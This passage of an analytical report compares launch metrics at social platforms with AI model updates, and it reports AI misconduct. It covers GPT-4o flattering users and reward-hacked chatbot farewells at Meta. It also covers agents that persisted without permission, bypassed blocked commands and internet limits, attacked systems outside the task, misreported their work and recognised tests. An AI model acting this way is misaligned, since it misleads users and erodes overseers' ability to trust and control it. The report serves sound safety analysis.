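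| Subject | OpenAI | The New York Times | The Times's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users who tried the model liked it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily | Four employees |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off | One member of the team |
| Sycophancy | Hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it | Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss it | Three employees |

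The first two rows are consistent, although OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns" where the Times's sources speak of return visits. The third row is harder to reconcile. OpenAI's statement could be true if the channel wasn't part of the formal testing, and the article doesn't say exactly when the team created it. The difference matters because a warning that the model was too eager to validate people would have described the fault precisely, giving OpenAI a stronger reason to stop the launch than a vague unease about tone. Dated messages from the channel would probably settle the question.

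Neither account gives the size of the A/B test or of the gain, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence for launching was. Georgetown Law also asked who had authorised the release, but the answer isn't in either account.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining right away. One had jokingly proposed a soggy cereal café, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law also lists more worrying replies, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

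OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The test group had used the same model without raising concerns. Each user saw only their own conversations, and one flattering answer may just seem like a good one. After the launch, people could compare examples in public and see that ChatGPT was calling many of them geniuses.

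The rollback returned users to a model that was still sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, although Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Most of these cases can't be due to the April update, HH, because it was available for less than a week and OpenAI had begun receiving worrying emails from users in March. But they show why it mattered which older version OpenAI chose to restore.

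### LUPO and the longer history of user feedback

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a longer history of training on users' reactions than OpenAI's phrase "additional" reward signal, used for the thumbs data, may suggest. In a passage that ziyunli quotes in a blog post of the same title, the article attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT showed people such pairs millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

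Pre-release versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But GPT-4o did so well with users that engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The Journal attributes the name LUPO to unnamed people involved in the training, and the quoted passage doesn't identify the staff who gave the warnings.

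A common way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If users pick the flattering answer 55% of the time, its score is higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. With a million comparisons, the standard error of that 55% is only 0.05 percentage points. A slight taste for flattery, which no single user may be aware of, becomes a very precise training signal. (The passage doesn't say whether LUPO used this formula.)

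The two accounts can both be right, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are different data from pairwise choices. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also fits the Journal's version quite well. It describes learning from thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, and attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in an online question session that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used that feedback.

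### Why users' approval doesn't reveal the fault

The April test had the same weakness as Facebook's tests of MSI, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training and then counted them in the A/B test. If users tend to rate agreement highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that uses them.

Experiments suggest that people do tend to approve of responses that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people do. When an online community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

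The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The sycophantic version of the AI endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other version did so less often. People who talked to the sycophantic version became 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between the two versions based on those ratings would have launched the sycophantic one.

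People may also choose flattery when they have tried the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Asking people about usefulness might therefore have provided information that asking them to choose between models did not.

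Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, different system prompts and tested whether it stuck to correct answers when a user kept pressing for a wrong one. Accuracy under this pressure was 81.9% with a prompt that put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special prompt and 8.7% with a strongly sycophantic one. Two groups of about 200 people then used the versions to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one.

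With about 50 people per version in each study, the method in section 1 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or larger, so the studies could have missed a moderate preference for extra flattery. Still, the result suggests that making a model more sycophantic doesn't always win more approval. The evidence that candour lowers approval seems stronger. If that holds for ChatGPT, the kind of A/B test that favoured HH could also show worse results for an attempt to fix it.

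Users' preference for the model seems to have been real, so a larger A/B test would only have confirmed it. A/B tests also easily miss rare harms (see section 5). OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 100,000 people in each group, a test could reliably detect a change in that rate only if it was about 47% or more. In April, OpenAI also wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

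A direct test of sycophancy is much easier. The tester can ask the model to comment on the same essay twice, claiming to be its author in one of the requests, and compare the praise. The tester can also question a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it. If an update raises a model's rate of agreement with users' stated opinions from 72% to 80% on 1,000 stored questions, the difference is more than four standard errors. Anthropic, the competitor that makes Claude, developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was still working on its own at the time of the launch.

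### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

Engineers at Meta have published figures for a trade-off that OpenAI described only in words. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart, which happens for about one message in a thousand. They then used the prediction as a reward, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety, and ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version:

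| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert annotators' judgements. Users gave the third version the most hearts, but it had the lowest helpfulness score. Launch reviewers who looked only at hearts would have counted it as a big success.

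The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. But the farewells explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. Replies with "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, so raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would by itself add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone, which is harder to filter out because users sometimes want cheerfulness.

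The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. But it predicted hearts very well: its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with A/B test results for ten earlier models. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using it to screen releases, but only together with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. OpenAI also had separate checks, but none covered sycophancy.

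Thumbs-up feedback caused similar trouble in another Meta project. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that predictions of thumbs-up looked like a good reward because they agreed closely with the project's main preference model. But users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and the paper compares the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy. After a failed experiment, the engineers stopped using these predictions as a direct reward and kept them only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses. This limits how strongly training can optimize for them but doesn't remove the bias.

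### What came from the platforms

Han and colleagues say that their method draws on recommender systems, which have long learned from clicks, views and likes. They cite Facebook's work on predicting clicks and a paper on YouTube's recommendations by Paul Covington, the engineer who said that the choice of metric wasn't up to his team. The signal they use, a heart, is similar to Facebook's "love" reaction.

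At OpenAI, the influence came through people and working methods. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company hired thousands of people after ChatGPT's success, many from large technology companies that try to keep users looking at a screen. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had worked at Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023 he brought in an outside company to measure how often people used the chatbot. "This was controversial at the time," he said, because researchers cared about impressive demonstrations and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

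OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT to fix code, but less reliable for someone who is lonely. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people in which those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their problems may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either way it would count as a success if measured by return visits.

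In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig for $1.1 billion in stock. Statsig makes testing software, and its description of Facebook's holdouts appears in section 7. Its founder, Vijaye Raji, had spent about a decade at Facebook and became OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications. He reported to Fidji Simo, who had run Facebook's main app before leading Instacart and had joined OpenAI a few weeks earlier. The purchase came months after the GPT-4o update, so it can't have influenced that launch, but it suggests that OpenAI responded to a misleading A/B test by investing more in testing. This could be sensible, since the same software can monitor a guardrail metric for sycophancy as easily as a count of daily users.

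Which of the two matters more depends on the company's goals. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to outside experts, safer. Some users found it cold. Four employees told the Times that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

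A sycophancy score doesn't reflect the views of the users who missed GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated was perhaps 100,000 people. One wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. Some may have depended on it in an unhealthy way and others may have just liked a warmer style, but a thumbs-up doesn't show which kind of user gave it.

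### What OpenAI promised

Between its two explanations, OpenAI promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before every launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking one, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests
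- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch
- give long-term satisfaction more weight when it collects and uses feedback
- let users choose between several default personalities
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The first promise most directly addresses the April decision, because it would let reviewers stop a launch over a concern that nobody has measured. But OpenAI didn't say who would decide or how serious the testers' doubts would have to be. Reviewers who thought "slightly off" was too weak a reason to stop the launch in April could decide the same under the new rule. Sycophancy tests are easier to enforce, but they protect only against a fault OpenAI already knows about.

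The promise on long-term satisfaction is harder to keep than it sounds. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were satisfied when they left the conversation, and some may have stayed satisfied even if they never made up with the other person. Letting users choose a personality could help people who want bluntness, but it also lets others ask for constant agreement.

In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone outside to verify them.

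## OpenAI: the GPT-6.1 Astra release stopped in September 2026

Seventeen months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, another new version that was better in some ways and worse in others. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release after internal safety tests. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal didn't name.

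### What fell short

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the release was stopped because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. The reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole, so it isn't clear who made it or whether anyone argued for launching.

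Much less is known about what users missed. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports Jain's comment that the model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became hard. The reports include no benchmark scores, user ratings or A/B results.

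The improvement and the faults may be connected. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in each of 100 tasks. In 60 there is a permitted way around it, and in the other 40 it is a rule the agent should respect. An agent that always persists could finish all 100 tasks, compared with none for an agent that always gives up, but it would break a rule in 40 of them. A company that counted only finished tasks would record those violations as successes, much as flattery had counted as quality in OpenAI's thumbs-up data.

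### How OpenAI tests for these faults

The public doesn't know which two evaluations GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes tests of the same qualities. In one, a second model has just blocked the agent's command, and the agent fails if it tries something similar or gets round the block. In another, the agent meets a barrier during office work, such as an "access denied" message. In a third, the agent is given an extremely hard hacking exercise, with an easier target planted on a server it has no permission to attack.

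OpenAI also replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools, and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused command | Retrying or bypassing the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Barrier at work | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
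| Planted target | Mounting a substantial attack on it | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office tasks, with rules on when to ask | Unintended result, such as an unauthorised purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed staff tasks | Serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Two further tests cover honesty. One counts false claims in an agent's final report on a programming task, such as a claim that it has checked its work. The other removes the search tool and checks whether the model admits that it couldn't search. GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times as often as GPT-6 Astra in the first and ten times as often in the second.

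GPT-6 Astra therefore set a high standard for GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra had caused unintended results in 6% of the office tasks, its rate would have been twice that of GPT-6 Astra but still lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

Deliberately difficult tests can catch rare harms that an A/B test would miss. Even the replay of more than 54,000 tasks produced only 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra. By the method in section 1, a replay of that size would reliably detect a change only if a successor misbehaved about 70% more often. The barrier test makes failure common, so with 500 runs per model (an invented number), it could reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 19% to 26%. However, such tests don't show how often the fault would occur in ordinary use.

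Good scores are also hard to trust if the model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Partly for that reason, Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, treats some apparent improvements as possible warning signs. A bad score is harder to dismiss, although a model might also misbehave because it treats nothing in the test as real.

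The UK government's AI Security Institute raised that possibility about its own results. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked outside software projects that were not part of the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway, so overstepping in a test doesn't by itself stop a launch.

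### The release review in 2026

OpenAI's clearest rule concerns use inside the company. In July, some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which an Astra model must pass before staff can use it. It also added a period of restricted access before more employees get the model as a coding agent. Software monitors what the model does with its tools. OpenAI says staff who receive a top-priority alert from this monitoring are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

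The card gives many results for public releases, but no pass marks. To test for emotional reliance, for example, OpenAI has simulated users hold long conversations with the model and measures the share of replies that comply with its policies. A separate test covers users under 18. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for its models' underlying behaviour, so a bad enough score could presumably block a launch, but outsiders can't tell how bad it would have to be.

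OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included scores for sycophancy. OpenAI's list of contents for the GPT-6 Astra card has no heading for it in the sections on safety, health and alignment, though another evaluation may include a test for it. The honesty tests don't replace a sycophancy test, because a model can report its work accurately and still tell a user that a bad business plan is brilliant.

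Routine updates now get much of the same testing as new models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for October updates to its smaller models, including one to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an update on 7 October, has sections on mental health, emotional conversations with simulated users, refused commands, barriers at work and honesty. It also includes a new test, "Blocker Deception", which, judging by the name, checks whether a model admits what stopped it. The timing would fit a response to GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI may already have been working on the test.

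Similar tests don't guarantee a similar review, since a company might debate a flagship model at length but quickly approve a small one with the same score. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for earlier GPT-5 models, which is reasonable if the risks are similar. But a change to the system prompt may have contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, and a company can make such a change without releasing a new model.

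Anthropic and Google also publish documents with their releases. In 2025 Anthropic's system cards covered sycophancy as well as deception, so they were more useful for finding a fault like GPT-4o's. Google's cards for its Gemini models were shorter and mostly compared a new version with an older one on policy violations and the tone of its refusals. Outsiders still need to know which small updates each company puts through these tests and what result would stop an update.

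### The promises of May 2025

Compared with the promises listed in section 9, the record is mixed:

| Promise | Evidence by November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve behaviour before every launch, and let faults such as deception block one even on qualitative evidence | OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra partly over deception, but it had measured the fault | Partly kept |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Reports on GPT-6.1 Astra mention evaluations, not testers' impressions | Not shown |
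| Add sycophancy tests and improve other evaluations and A/B tests | Sycophancy scores for GPT-5, and many new offline tests since | Partly kept |
| Check more thoroughly against the Model Spec | Tests of honesty, respect for restrictions and protection of teenagers cover parts of it | Partly kept |
| Sometimes let volunteers try a model first | Staff get restricted early access, which is different | Not shown |
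| Give long-term satisfaction more weight | The card's short account of training doesn't explain how users' ratings count | Not shown |
| Offer several default personalities | ChatGPT gained preset personalities in August 2025 | Kept |
| Announce even subtle updates and their limitations | OpenAI published documents for several routine updates in October 2026, but outsiders can't count unannounced ones | Partly kept |

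Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra didn't test the hardest part of the first promise, which is stopping a launch over a concern that nobody has measured. Reviewers can stop a launch much more easily when they have measurements to cite. OpenAI had two evaluations with worse results, and there was no report of an A/B test in the model's favour.

### Why OpenAI may have stopped it

A better launch process is a plausible explanation. Jain's reasons match qualities that OpenAI had begun to test in detail, and they fit the company's first promise. OpenAI had also delayed a release before. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, because the company wanted more time for safety tests. That delay was easier to justify, since OpenAI could not recall the model once people had downloaded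 it.

OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. It had paused training for two weeks in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 September another agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software flagged this after 15 minutes, that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, and that OpenAI said the model involved wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents due that week, and a request by Florida's attorney general for a court order against new OpenAI models without outside safety checks. Another incident, this time with a newly released model, would have been extremely awkward.

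These two explanations are hard to separate because the incidents changed the process. For example, OpenAI built the test with the planted target after the Hugging Face attack. The pressure may also have made the faults harder to fix before October. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and train it further, but training of its most advanced models was paused.

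OpenAI faced commercial pressure to release the model. Anthropic released a new model on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might dislike a delay, though they might dislike another security breach more.

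OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and according to the LessWrong review, its successor could be trained largely within a week. OpenAI's cheaper models also kept improving. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that GPT-6.1 Terra came out on 26 October at half the price of the model it replaced. By OpenAI's figures, it made errors on 4.3% of deliberately tricky requests at maximum reasoning effort, close to the results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the class just below Astra in price. A good GPT-6.1 Sol would make it easier to do without GPT-6.1 Astra, but it doesn't explain the bad test results. If OpenAI's reasons had been purely commercial, it could have skipped the version without telling a newspaper that the model was deceptive.

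Dated records would help decide between these explanations. If OpenAI set its pass marks before testing GPT-6.1 Astra and rejected the model before 20 September, the process probably deserves most of the credit. It would deserve less if OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol despite the same faults.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This was between 17 and 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. By then, OpenAI had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them.

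The new model still had some of the old problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary, which says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, so thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

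Leaving out an obstacle resembles the second fault that Jain described in September. OpenAI may have found the fault milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, or may have accepted it because the model stayed within its scope. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same test to tell which.

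## What the cases share and what carries over to AI updates

The table compares the main cases by how each company decided, what went wrong and how long the correction took.

| Case | Deciding metric | Other evidence available | Who could block | What failed | How it was noticed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search, 2009–2011 | Raters' relevance grades | Live experiments | Launch reviewers | Content farms ranked well | Public complaints | About two years |
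| YouTube, 2012–2019 | Watch time | Surveys and many other measures | Senior managers | Recommendations spread borderline videos | Staff warnings and outside critics | At least two years after a staff proposal |
| Facebook's MSI, 2018 | MSI | Surveys and a six-month holdout | Executives, finally Zuckerberg | Angry posts gained reach | Staff research, publishers and parties | Over two years to a partial fix |
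| Facebook's fixes, 2019–2020 | MSI and sessions | Tests showing less harmful content | Managers, policy, legal and press staff | Fixes came late or weakened | Staff objections | 14 months for the angry reaction |
| LinkedIn's automatic tuning | Viral actions | Two other metrics with limits | Software enforcing the limits | No harm reported | – | – |
| Google's ads on phones | Revenue in short tests | Experiments lasting months | Not published | Too many ads, which people learned to ignore | The longer experiments | Two years to halve the number |
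| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users' reactions in an A/B test | Expert testers' doubts | Safety reviewers, but not over sycophancy | The model flattered users | Public complaints | Three days to the start of the rollback |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Safety evaluations | Better persistence on hard tasks | Not published | The model overstepped its scope and misreported its work | Tests before launch | Stopped before release |

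In five of the eight cases (Search, YouTube, MSI, ads and GPT-4o), the deciding metric looked good while something it didn't measure got worse. Each company learned of the problem from evidence other than the metric, often just people complaining.

The other three cases break this pattern. LinkedIn reported no harm to its members, though its three published metrics might have missed it. OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6.1 Astra found the faults in time. At Facebook in 2019 and 2020, staff had already measured the harm, and the metric mainly made the remedy look undesirable. Instagram's full-screen feed, which isn't in the table, is also an exception, because usage data and complaints both counted against it.

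The power to block a launch doesn't explain the difference between good and bad outcomes. Facebook gave that power to more departments than any other company in these cases did, and those departments used it to stop fixes.

The correction times are only roughly comparable. OpenAI could restore an older model in a day, while Facebook had to deal with publishers who had spent two years adapting. But the model that OpenAI restored was still sycophantic, and the company didn't replace it as the default until August. Most of the cases also went wrong badly enough for somebody to write about them, so they can't show how often launches fail.

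### How a model update differs from a ranking change

A ranking change reorders items that mostly exist already, whereas a model update changes the answers themselves, in every use at once. A reward that makes a model more agreeable about business plans may also make it more agreeable about symptoms, contracts and code.

This can spread a fault quickly, but it also gives A/B tests of models an advantage. Facebook's test groups saw posts that publishers had written for the old formula, whereas people who test a new model get its real answers from the first day. Users, however, take time to change. In its first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

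Using the same signal for training and judging is also a more serious problem in a model. Facebook used MSI both to rank posts and to approve launches, but training changes the answers themselves to raise the signal. Suppose that training on thumbs-up ratings raises approval by 4 points, of which 1 comes from better answers and 3 from flattery. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings will show the full 4-point gain, while a separate measure of quality would show a gain of 1.

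AI companies also make fewer, larger updates. Google made about 13 launches a day in 2023, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Netflix chose its proxy by studying 123 past tests, and a company with five updates a year would need almost 25 years to collect that many. But such a company can spend weeks examining each update. That advantage may be shrinking, since OpenAI was publishing documents for several routine updates a month by October 2026.

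Many users of a model are businesses that build products on it. Their customers may never see a thumbs-up button, so a test inside ChatGPT can miss a change that breaks a company's customer-service tool. Testing on businesses directly is much less precise, because each one probably needs the same version for all its customers. With 500 businesses in each group, the smallest difference the method in section 1 can detect is about 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.004 for a million individual users per group. But businesses, unlike most individuals, can run their own tests before they switch.

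Averages don't reveal rare, severe harms on either social media platforms or AI products, but an AI model can also produce harmful content that no user has ever posted. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, a tester needs to find no failures in about 300,000 conversations. Even at that rate, a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 1,000 failures daily.

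Finally, unlike a ranking formula, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the tests will show a rate of 0.1%. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary EU code for developers of the most advanced models, asks companies to minimise this kind of deception during evaluations. Live A/B tests have an advantage here because the model is doing ordinary work for ordinary users.

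### Arguments about the analogy

Engineers and regulators have both compared AI models with social media. Meta's researchers wrote that their method of training on users' heart reactions drew on recommender systems. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Those rules also cover large social media platforms. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service", which qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a prompt.

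Vermeulen and Lemoine, who wrote *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), had argued for this classification three years earlier. ChatGPT was then about to let people search, in principle, all websites, which is how the DSA defines a search engine. They see the decision as a sign that the law can cover services that didn't exist when legislators wrote it. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* stresses that the Commission looked at what the service does, not what OpenAI calls it.

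One reason for caution is that, according to Mondaq, the DSA's duties on content moderation, recommender systems and data for researchers don't correspond neatly to the EU's separate AI Act. For example, Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that services with recommender systems must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. A social network can meet this requirement with a chronological feed, but a model has no equivalent neutral order for its answers.

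OpenAI's defence of return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful is also an objection to the analogy with social media. But after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. For those users the analogy may understate the problem, because a social media feed doesn't reply to what someone confides.

The analogy is most useful for launch decisions, where AI companies use the same kinds of tests and metrics as social media platforms and have made some of the same mistakes. It is a poor guide to how harmful a particular fault will be.

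### Practices for model updates

Keeping one metric out of training would restore some of the independence that OpenAI's thumbs ratings lacked. That metric should measure something other than users' immediate approval, such as whether experts find the answers correct, or whether people still think the advice was good a month later. Holding back some users' ratings for the launch test isn't enough, because those users like flattery too. Keeping a separate metric takes expert time and gives up a signal that might have improved training.

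The protection also wears off if staff keep choosing between versions by the same metric, because of the winner's curse. They would then need to rescore the winner on unused questions.

Long-run holdouts may suit chatbots better than feeds because one person's conversation with a chatbot is mostly separate from everyone else's, whereas on Facebook angrier posts reached people in the holdout too. The cause of a decline is also easier to find, since six months would cover two or three major updates to a model like GPT-4o, compared with about 2,400 launches at Google. But the company would have to pay for the computing power to run an old model for the holdout group, and would knowingly withhold safety fixes from those users. The comparison also fails if many people in the group hear about the new version and leave for a competitor, because those who stay are no longer typical.

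OpenAI tested its training changes one at a time and then evaluated the combined model in April 2025, but testing the combination didn't help because no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the launch process.

With a suitable measure, the company could test the full combination and then remove one change at a time. For ten changes this takes 11 versions, while testing every combination takes 1,024. In the example from section 9, removing any one of the three changes would have put the candid answer back in front. With four such changes, removing one wouldn't be enough, so this method would fail to find the cause. Training 11 large models is also expensive, so a company might have to test groups of changes instead.

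Reviewers who overrule testers could be required to write down what the testers noticed, what evidence outweighed it, who decided and which later finding would reverse the decision. In the GPT-4o case, this would have forced somebody to ask what the testers meant by "slightly off". Samwald and colleagues already ask companies to track key decisions in their risk assessments, so that the EU's AI Office can see them on request.

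Writing a page takes little time, but it creates a document that could end up in court, as messages from Google and Meta did. A manager worried about this may write something bland. The practice also fails if managers decide first and then write reasons to fit the decision, or if testers stop raising doubts because they are always overruled.

A reviewer who can block updates will sometimes block a good one. Suppose that 5% of updates are bad, and that reviewers block 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would block 4.5 bad and 9.5 good ones, so about two thirds of their vetoes would be mistakes. A company with five major updates a year would have about one unnecessary delay every two years, which is tolerable if a bad update can seriously hurt people. Google, at its rate of launches, would have more than 450 a year. AI companies can therefore use stricter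 reviewers than search engines can, at least for their major updates.

A veto is of little use if the reviewer's pay depends on growth. Samwald and colleagues suggest making at least one senior executive responsible for monitoring systemic risks but not for research or products. They also count anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Judging by Facebook's experience, the veto should also apply to engagement changes at least as strictly as to safety fixes.

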